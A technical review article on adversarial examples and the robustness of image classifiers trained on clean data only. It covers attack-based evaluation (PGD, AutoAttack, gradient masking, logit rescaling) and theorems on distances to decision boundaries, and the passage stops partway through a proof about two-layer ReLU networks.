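# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers trained on clean data only

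## Clean-only training, partial robustness and how both are measured

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network correctly labels a large set of example images. These networks make few mistakes on new images of the same kind. Yet for nearly every image that such a network classifies correctly, there is another image that it gets wrong, even though a person would notice no difference between the two. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is robust to the extent that no such perturbation exists.

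The standard defense is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the network throughout training and trains the network on them. It works better than most alternatives but takes a lot of computation. Occasionally, a network trained without adversarial examples also resists attacks by its developers. It is then necessary to check whether the network is robust or the attacks missed adversarial examples that exist, and, if it is robust, what in the data, architecture or training made it so.

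A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is where those regions meet. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that finding an adversarial example means finding a nearby point on the other side of that boundary. The boundary is far away along most random directions, so random noise changes the label only if its variance is very large. An attack searches for the few directions along which the boundary is very close.

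### Norms, radii and attackers

Researchers run most of these tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), usually scaled between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the picture. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

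A threat model defines what the attacker may change and by how much. It usually permits every perturbation δ whose norm is at most a radius ε, provided the altered image still has values between 0 and 1. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files. With the ℓ2 norm, the usual radius is 0.5. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while one of ℓ2 length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only about 2.3 steps, although the attacker may concentrate it on a few pixels. Both are tiny compared with the distance between random points in the cube of possible CIFAR images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between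 two such points as 512, which puts them about 22.6 apart.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, weights and training data, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel value. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around this limit by computing adversarial examples on a substitute network and trying them on the target. Published robustness figures normally come from white-box attacks, on the reasoning that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

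### Where clean-only training begins and ends

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the N training images small:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives the true label yᵢ a lower probability. Adversarial training replaces each term by its worst case within the threat model:

(1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ)

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the procedure approximates it by repeatedly attacking the current network. Clean-only training is any training that never generates adversarial examples.

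That definition includes training on images with random noise, since the noise is not chosen to fool the network. It also includes penalties, such as one on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient penalty is a borderline case because an attacker uses the same gradient, but the training procedure never uses it to perturb an image. Generative objectives, which also train the network to estimate how likely an image is, and pre-training without labels also count. A clean-only classifier may therefore have had substantial additions to plain training, and a result obtained with one of these additions does not carry over to plain training.

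### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD, which approximates the inner maximum above. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual form for the ℓ∞ norm:

1. Take the clean image x and add to every value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
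3. Move every value by a step α in whichever direction raises the loss, that is, add α · sign(∇L).
4. Project: where a value now differs from the clean one by more than ε, bring it back to exactly ε away, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, often 100.

Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient component. This suits an ℓ∞ limit because, if the loss were linear, moving every value by the full α in the direction that increases the loss would raise it the most. For the ℓ2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ whenever it is longer than ε.

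The loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. Softmax converts the network's raw class scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, into class probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

### AutoAttack, and why its figure is an upper bound

PGD has settings, and with a poor step size or an unsuitable loss it can miss adversarial examples that a better-tuned attack finds. To take the choice out of the evaluator's hands, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks:

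- APGD on cross-entropy is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the attack halves it and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled.
- APGD on the "difference of logits ratio" uses the same procedure with another loss and aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. In its simplest form this loss is minus the true class's lead over its best rival, divided by the gap between the largest and the third largest logit.
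- FAB searches for the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss inside a given radius.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries. It uses the class scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks is useful because a single attack can greatly overestimate robustness. On one network, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of the test images correctly classified, while the same procedure with the logit-ratio loss left none. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight.

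Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly both at the image and at every permitted point around it. No one can check every point, so an attack can miss errors that exist, but any error it finds proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore and colleagues also note, and a better attack can only lower it.

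It is hard to predict how far a defence's measured accuracy may drop under a different attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced the accuracy of one clean-only defence to 11%, from 62% under AutoAttack. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report that their own network has 76.63% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers, but only 70.59% against adversarial examples computed on a different network.

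The bound holds only if the attack stays within its perturbation limit. An early version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than the defence's threat model allowed, so its figures were wrong. They now recommend saving the final adversarial images to disk and testing them with a separate script.

### What ordinary networks score, and at which radius

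At ε = 8/255, an ordinary network has practically no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline of Salvatore and colleagues, a WideResNet-28-10 (a wider variant of the common ResNet design), classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0% under attack. The baseline of Habibi and colleagues, a ResNet-50, has 82.17% clean accuracy and 0.31% robust accuracy. For comparison, one adversarially trained network reported by Yu and colleagues has 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% under AutoAttack. A clean-only network that scored 40% or 60% at this radius would therefore have robustness that plain training does not produce.

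A classifier's robust accuracy can be zero at 8/255 and still be above zero at smaller radii. The margin of a correctly classified image is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its predicted label. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a margin larger than ε. At ε = 0 this equals the clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The WideResNet's robust accuracy falls from 94.78% at ε = 0 to zero by ε = 8/255.

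Croce and Hein measured accuracy under attack at two radii for JEM-0, a classifier whose training includes a generative objective but no adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy is 92.82%, which AutoAttack reduces to 42.55% at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255. The attacks therefore turned a correct answer into an error within 4/255 for half of all test images, and doubling the radius added another 36%. These 2020 measurements come from a rather unusual network and don't establish how fast accuracy falls in general, but they do show how much measured robustness depends on the radius, ε. JEM-0 is quite robust at 4/255 and hardly robust at 8/255, so "partially robust" is meaningful only with a stated radius, which a reader can easily overlook in a table heading.

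### When the gradient points the wrong way

PGD can only work if the gradient is informative. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist nearby, but the local gradient does not point towards them, so gradient attacks fail. The usual causes are non-differentiable steps, randomness and vanishing gradients. The problem is also called obfuscated gradients, after the best-known paper on it, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

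A non-differentiable step, such as rounding the pixel values or keeping only the strongest activations in a layer, makes the network's output jump. Between jumps, the gradient carries no information about what lies beyond the next one. Croce and Hein found a clear example in a network that keeps only the strongest activations and has 79.28% clean accuracy. FAB did not lower its accuracy at all, while the two APGD attacks lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%, and a longer run on 500 images lowered it to 8.0%. A black-box attack has less information than a white-box attack and should not do better, so when it does, that is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

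If a classifier adds fresh noise to each input or transforms it at random, every call returns a different gradient, and a step that works for one random draw may be useless for the next. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of such a classifier over a two-dimensional slice of image space and found many sharp spikes. The surface was much smoother when they fixed the random draws.

The remedy that both they and Croce and Hein take from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner is expectation over transformation, or EoT. At each step the attacker computes the gradient K times at the same point, with K different random draws, and follows the average:

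(1/K) Σₖ ∇L(f(x̂; random draw k), y)

The attacker then maximizes the expected loss rather than the loss on any one draw. For random classifiers, AutoAttack uses K = 20 draws, and Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 evaluations. AutoAttack omits FAB because its solutions lie so close to the boundary that a small fluctuation undoes them. Twenty draws may be too few, since the attack kept improving up to about 100 draws in tests by Zhang and colleagues. A score under "AutoAttack with EoT" is therefore hard to judge without knowing K.

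### A worked example: saturated logits

Vanishing gradients can arise from nothing more than the way computers store numbers. For an image with true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i.

Suppose that only one wrong class matters and that the true class leads it by Δ logits. Then p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), and the two coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign. The first term lowers the true class's logit, and the second raises the wrong class's logit.

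A 32-bit floating-point number carries 24 significant binary digits, so 1 + exp(−Δ) rounds to exactly 1 once exp(−Δ) falls below 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This corresponds to a lead Δ above 24 · ln 2, about 17. The computed p_y is then 1, and the true-class term becomes zero. The rival's term remains nonzero because 32-bit arithmetic can represent much smaller numbers when they are not added to 1. It also becomes zero once exp(−Δ) is too small to represent, which Yu and colleagues put at a lead of 103.28.

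| Lead Δ | Exact size of both coefficients | True-class term in 32 bits | Rival term in 32 bits | Size of both after dividing the logits by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | −6.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.49 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.45 |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At a lead of 20, the attack still moves because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value as small as 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ is enough. But it now follows ∇z_rival alone instead of the correct direction, ∇(z_rival − z_y), and the two differ in sign on many pixels. At a lead of 110, the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point and the evaluator records the image as robust.

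Dividing all logits by 100 fixes this. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predictions and adversarial examples don't change. But the lead of 110 becomes 1.1, which makes both coefficients large enough for the computer to represent. (The division also multiplies the whole gradient by 1/100, but this doesn't change the output of the sign function.) The logit-ratio loss in AutoAttack avoids the problem without this step, because any common factor in the logits cancels out of the fraction.

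Rounding error can make a network look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without rescaling, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect; rescaling gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu and colleagues later attacked the same network, whose clean accuracy is 81.30%. An attack using plain cross-entropy left 79.12% of the images correctly classified. Rescaling the logits at every step reduced this to 40.12%, close to the 39.77% from the much longer AutoAttack run, so rounding error accounted for about half of the apparent robustness.

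Yu and colleagues also derive the scale that keeps the useful part of the gradient as large as possible relative to rounding error. With two classes, the best rescaled lead t satisfies t = 1 + exp(−t), which gives about 1.28. An earlier method set the lead to 1, which is nearly as good (40.15% on this network). On the other CIFAR-10 networks that they attacked at the usual ℓ∞ radius, rescaling lowered the score by between 0.6 and 3.2 points, so floating-point error explains one large failure and a small bias elsewhere. The effect is still relevant to clean-only training, because cross-entropy loss keeps decreasing as leads grow, long after every training image is classified correctly.

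### Adaptive attacks and what a non-zero score can mean

EoT and rescaling are general fixes, but many defences need an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence. Typically, the evaluator finds the component that disrupts the gradient, replaces it with a smooth substitute, computes adversarial examples on the modified classifier and then tries them on the original. Zimmermann and colleagues have proposed a check on the attack itself, which Zhang and colleagues apply. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that an adversarial example is certain to exist close to every image, then runs the attack on the retrained network. If the attack finds none, it was too weak to support any claim about the original network.

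A non-zero score for a clean-only classifier has three possible explanations. The classifier may have small-radius robustness, meaning that its margins are real but small. Testing at several radii will then show the score collapsing as ε grows. The classifier may instead have provable robustness, meaning that a mathematical proof guarantees the same prediction within some distance of the image. Or the attack may have missed adversarial examples that exist inside the radius.

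Only a proof gives a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy. In an example from Croce and Hein, using the MNIST handwritten digits and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a network trained for provable robustness has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of less than one percentage point. Without a proof, the true value could be anywhere from zero up to the attack score.

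## Theorems on the distance to the nearest error

Nobody can compute a large network's margins exactly, but theorems bound the distance from an image to the nearest error for whole families of classifiers and data. Some seem to rule out robustness for every classifier, however it is trained, so their assumptions matter.

### The linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight, adds a constant b, and picks the class from the sign of the score f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction pushes the score towards zero. This changes the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁. The label flips once the change exceeds |f(x)|, so the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is

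|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

The ℓ2 distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, with the ℓ2 norm of the weights in place of the ℓ1 norm.

Suppose that a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each either 1 or −1, and gives some image a score of 10. An attacker can bring the score to zero by changing every input value by ε = 10/3,072, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel. The change in score then has a standard deviation of ε√3,072, or about 55ε, which is about 1/55 of the worst perturbation's 3,072ε. Even at ε = 8/255, the standard deviation is only 1.74, and a random perturbation would flip this image's label about once in 200 million draws.

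For other weights, the ratio is ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, which lies between 1/√n and 1. It equals 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel, and then a random perturbation moves the score as far as the worst-case one. The gap between the two is therefore large only when the weight is spread over many pixels.

### Random directions and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version of this result for the ℓ2 norm. If the boundary is flat and the input has d dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one. If an attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor is about √(d/m), so an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest.

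A neural network's boundary is curved, so the theorem also limits how sharply it can bend. At each point on the boundary between two classes, there is a largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. The smallest radius of these balls is q. The factor √(d/m) still holds approximately if q is at least 5d/m times the image's margin, multiplied by a constant close to 1 for large m. For the attacker with 1% of the dimensions, q must be at least 500 times the margin. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10 space, it must exceed 15,000 times the margin.

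Because this radius is hard to estimate in high dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues tested the predicted factor instead. They ran attacks in random subspaces on 1,000 images for each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). In subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions, the average factor was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The boundaries also looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where the boundaries of two different classes meet. The boundaries of these ordinary networks were thus flat enough for the linear approximation to work, and such a network can withstand a lot of random noise even though its margins are tiny.

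### The Gaussian isoperimetric bound

A classifier that makes some errors under noise must also have errors close to most noisy images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a classical inequality to derive how close these errors must be. Let x₀ be an image that the classifier gets right. Each noisy copy of x₀ adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ be the share of copies that the classifier gets wrong. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ.

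1. Suppose first that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a plane at distance t from x₀. Only the noise component perpendicular to the plane matters, so μ = Φ(−t/σ) and t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).
2. Add to the half-space every point within ε of it. The plane moves ε closer to x₀, and the share of copies in the enlarged set is Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).
3. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no set of probability μ gains less from such an enlargement than a half-space does. For errors of any shape, the share of copies within ε of an error is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).
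4. This share reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the bound is about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, or about 5.5 for CIFAR-10. A typical noisy copy is thus more than 20 times closer to an error than to the clean image.

| Error rate μ at σ = 0.1 | At least half the copies lie within | Typical noise length divided by this distance |
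|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. For typical noisy copies to have a margin of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 radius, the error rate at σ = 0.1 must be below 3 in 10 million. On some images, networks have far higher error rates. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy images, and for about 40% of the test images, its error rate at σ = 0.1 was at least 0.1%. For each of these, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.31 of an error.

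They also ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to estimate the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the estimate was close to the largest value the inequality allows. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter, but they cannot be much longer unless the networks make fewer errors under noise.

The bound is much less informative in the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.23 changes each value by about 1/255 if it is spread evenly, and by 59/255 if it falls on a single value. The inequality alone does not determine how evenly the perturbation to the nearest error is spread, so it implies little about robustness at 8/255.

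### From noisy copies to the clean image

The bound applies to noisy copies, and the clean image x₀ may be much farther from any error. For example, a classifier could be right within a distance of 5.71 of x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond it. At σ = 0.1 it would get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong, because the length of the noise varies very little in 3,072 dimensions. A typical copy would be about 0.17 from an error, which is within the bound, while the clean image would be 5.71 from one.

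Extending the conclusion to the clean image requires assuming that the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the noise. The clean image's margin is then −σΦ⁻¹(μ). To test this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of a test image, then compared the predicted margin with the distance to the closest error that PGD could find. The two distances were close for most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

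The relation between the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error has exceptions in both directions. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found that label at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024. The opposite pattern appears in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently by rounding pixel values to black or white, yet has an accuracy of 78.2% under noise of σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Its decision boundary is far from flat, so robustness at a small radius does not imply high accuracy under noise.

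### Claims that adversarial examples are unavoidable

The same kind of geometry yields much stronger conclusions when applied to the distribution of the images themselves. In a space with concentration of measure, nearly all of the probability lies within a short distance of any set that contains at least half of it. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use this property twice to show that if a classifier gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, say 1%, then at least half of all inputs lie near the error region, and nearly all inputs lie near that half. Suppose images followed a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions. With a 1% error rate, at least half of them would lie within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% within 4.65, while a typical image would have a length of 55.

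Their theorem covers many distributions, including every distribution whose components are independent. For those, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of the n components. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find such changes in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the search doesn't protect the classifier. The components of a photograph are not independent, however, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Mahloujifar and his co-authors leave open whether real images have concentration of measure. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar limit for data on concentric spheres, where the distribution is known exactly.

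Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow any distribution with a bounded density. Let U be the highest density of a class in the cube of possible images, relative to an even spread, and suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class. For the ℓ2 norm, the share of the class that the classifier either gets wrong or gets right with a margin of at most ε is then at least

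1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For evenly spread data, U is 1 and the share is at least 93% at ε = 0.5. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but it has a large effect on U. Suppose a class evenly fills a smaller cube, with each pixel value covering only 90% of the possible range. For CIFAR-10 dimensions, U is then 0.9⁻³⁰⁷², about 10¹⁴¹, and the formula gives a positive share only when ε exceeds about 7.1. That is nearly a third of the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Real images are much more structured than this example, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them at the usual radii.

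The formula is the same for the ℓ∞ norm, and at a perturbation size of 8/255 it gives a negative bound even for evenly spread data. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve the bound much, because some sets nearly attain it.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a smooth function generates every image from d independent standard normal numbers, called latent variables. In the simplest case, smooth means that moving the latent variables by a distance r moves the image by at most Lr. If no class has more than half of the probability, at least 83% of images change label within a distance of 2L. If images are rescaled so that a typical one has a length of about √d, and L = 1, this distance is 20% of the image's length with 100 latent variables and 2% with 10,000. The result is therefore alarming only if the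 generator is smooth and has many latent variables.

This theorem holds for every way of labelling images, including the labels that people give. If photographs came from such a generator, tiny changes would also alter what people see in most of them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that, if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with many latent variables can produce the distribution of natural images. Suppose a classifier's label is stable up to a distance r when the altered image is also one that g can generate. Fawzi and colleagues prove that replacing every input with the closest image g can generate, and classifying that, makes the label stable up to r/2 against arbitrary perturbations.

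### Data that fill very little of the space

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal ask what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They call a distribution concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of very small volume. This property is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which is typical of distributions spread over the whole space.

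Their first theorem bounds the volume of the points on which a classifier is robust. The data is scaled so that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and A is the region that the classifier assigns to some class. A point in A is robust if the ball of radius ε around it lies inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a set to the volume of its enlargement, the robust points fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of A, where n is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.018 after the rescaling, so the robust points occupy less than one part in 10²⁴ of A. If the classifier is robust on nearly all images of a class, then nearly all of those images lie in this small volume.

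The condition is easy to meet in high dimensions. A cube with sides 2% shorter than those of the full cube has about 10⁻²⁷ of its volume. Small volume is not sufficient, however, because two classes could share the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation requirement in a second theorem. Each class must have a set that contains nearly all of its probability, and very little of its probability may lie within 2ε of another class's set. A robust classifier at radius ε then exists, because it can assign each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set.

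An example on a high-dimensional sphere escapes the earlier limits on robustness. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point P, with its density rising without limit near P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The bound by Shafahi and colleagues depends on the maximum density, so it gives no useful limit here, and a plane separates the classes robustly. For perturbations of size ε = 0.01, only a tenth of the first class lies close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed, and almost all of the second class is far from it. The example doesn't contradict the earlier theorems because it violates their assumptions. It doesn't provide a training method, and finding a robust classifier may be computationally hard even when one exists.

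The evidence about which kind of distribution real images have is indirect. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 perturbation that the best possible classifier can withstand. The ℓ2 norm of each image also doubles, so the extra dimensions don't change robustness relative to the size of the image. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly as many values and the same number of classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They suggest this is because CIFAR-10 photographs vary more than digits and so have a lower maximum density. But they didn't measure the density of either dataset, and they tested only particular networks, so the comparison supports their explanation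 without establishing a limit for CIFAR-10.

### Codimension

If images lie on a low-dimensional set, training on clean images only leaves the classifier unconstrained in most directions. Suppose the data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface of k dimensions, inside a space of d dimensions. The codimension d − k is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold.

Suppose two classes differ only in the first of 3,072 coordinates, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while all other coordinates are zero. A linear classifier with a first weight of 1 and all other weights equal to a labels every example correctly for any a. With a = 0, each example is at distance 1 from the decision boundary in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. With a = 0.5, the ℓ2 distance falls to 0.036 and the ℓ∞ distance to 0.00065. Testing on clean images cannot distinguish these two classifiers, because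 the other weights are always multiplied by zero, but an attacker can change all 3,072 coordinates.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove theorems based on this idea. They assume that each class has its own manifold and that a robust classifier must be correct everywhere in a tube of radius ε around each manifold. The tube has all d dimensions of the input space, even though the manifold has only k. Let ρ be the distance from the manifolds to the best possible boundary, on which every point is equally far from its two nearest classes.

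They also prove a result for a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on clean examples alone. This classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example, and it is correct throughout the tube if every point on the manifolds has a training example of its class within 2(ρ − ε). An input in the tube of one class is at most ε from that class's manifold, so it is at most ε + 2(ρ − ε) = 2ρ − ε from a training example with the right label. Training examples of every other class are at least 2ρ − ε away. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with k but does not depend on d, so a high codimension does not harm this classifier.

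They compare it with an idealized form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only within balls of radius ρ around the training examples. To cover the tube, the balls need examples twice as dense, which for two parallel flat manifolds means at least 2^(k/2) times as many. The balls also fill very little of the tube. On a flat ten-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, with a regular grid of examples just dense enough that every point of the manifold has one within ε, balls of radius ε fill at most about 4 parts in a trillion of the tube. An actual adversarially trained network does not behave arbitrarily outside the balls, so this comparison is a worst case and doesn't measure how well adversarial training works.

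The best boundary also depends on the norm. For two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in about 3,000 dimensions, the best boundary for the ℓ2 norm is 1 away from both. The best boundary for the ℓ∞ norm comes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere, according to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula. A classifier can therefore be as robust as possible in one norm and weak in another, whether it was trained on clean or adversarial examples.

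### What remains possible for clean training

None of these theorems rules out robustness from clean data when the classes lie on thin, well-separated sets, and the nearest-neighbour result proves that it can occur. It is less clear how many examples a network would need. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that, if robust classifiers exist, a few training examples contain enough information to find one, but ordinary training may not find it. In the example with the free weights, solutions with margins of 1 and 0.036 fit the clean data equally well, and the margin depends on which solution gradient descent reaches.

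A low error rate under noise permits a large distance to the nearest error (the margin) but does not guarantee one, because the isoperimetric bound is only an upper limit on that distance. A very thin region of errors can reach almost to the clean image and still contain practically none of its noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate determines the margin, but measuring the rate can take many samples. To support a margin of 0.5 with noise of σ = 0.1, an evaluator would have to test about 10 million noisy copies of one image without finding an error. Randomized smoothing obtains a guarantee from far fewer samples by changing the classifier to return the most common label among the noisy copies.

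## Theorems on what gradient descent learns from clean data

In the linear example with 3,071 free weights, gradient descent does not change those weights. Every training image is zero in their coordinates, so the gradient of the loss with respect to them is zero. The classifier has the largest possible margin if these weights start at zero, but random starting values remain and reduce the margin.

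### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in a neural network with one hidden layer of m neurons. The sign of its score is the predicted class:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0)

The function max(·, 0) is the ReLU activation, and neuron i is active on x if wᵢ·x is positive. At the start, each of the d components of wᵢ is a random normal number with variance 1/d, and uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random. Training changes only the wᵢ. The training images lie in a linear subspace P, and ℓ of the d dimensions are orthogonal to it (ℓ is the codimension). The argument has four steps:

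1. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of the training images on which neuron i is active.
2. These images lie in P, so their sum does too. A gradient step therefore never changes ŵᵢ, the part of wᵢ orthogonal to P.
3. For any image in P, ŵᵢ·x is zero. The leftover parts have no effect on the training loss or on the accuracy for clean images.
4. When a perturbation leaves P, the score changes at a rate given by the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons. If k neurons are active, this is a sum of k independent random vectors, and its length is about √(kℓ/(md)).

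Melamed and her co-authors prove that this off-manifold slope is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). For CIFAR-10, they find that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions, ℓ would be 2,856, and with half the neurons active the slope would be about 0.68. An image with a score of 3 (a probability of 95%) would then be about 4.4 from the decision boundary if the slope stayed constant along the way. The image has a length of 55 in the theorem's scaling, where pixel values have a typical size of 1.

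The slope may change as neurons switch on and off, so a large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists. A second theorem proves that one exists by constructing it. For an image with a positive score, the attacker adds the leftover parts ŵᵢ of all neurons with negative uᵢ and subtracts those of all neurons with positive uᵢ. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so this change raises the input of every neuron with negative uᵢ and lowers the input of every neuron with positive uᵢ. The direction is the same for every image, apart from its sign.

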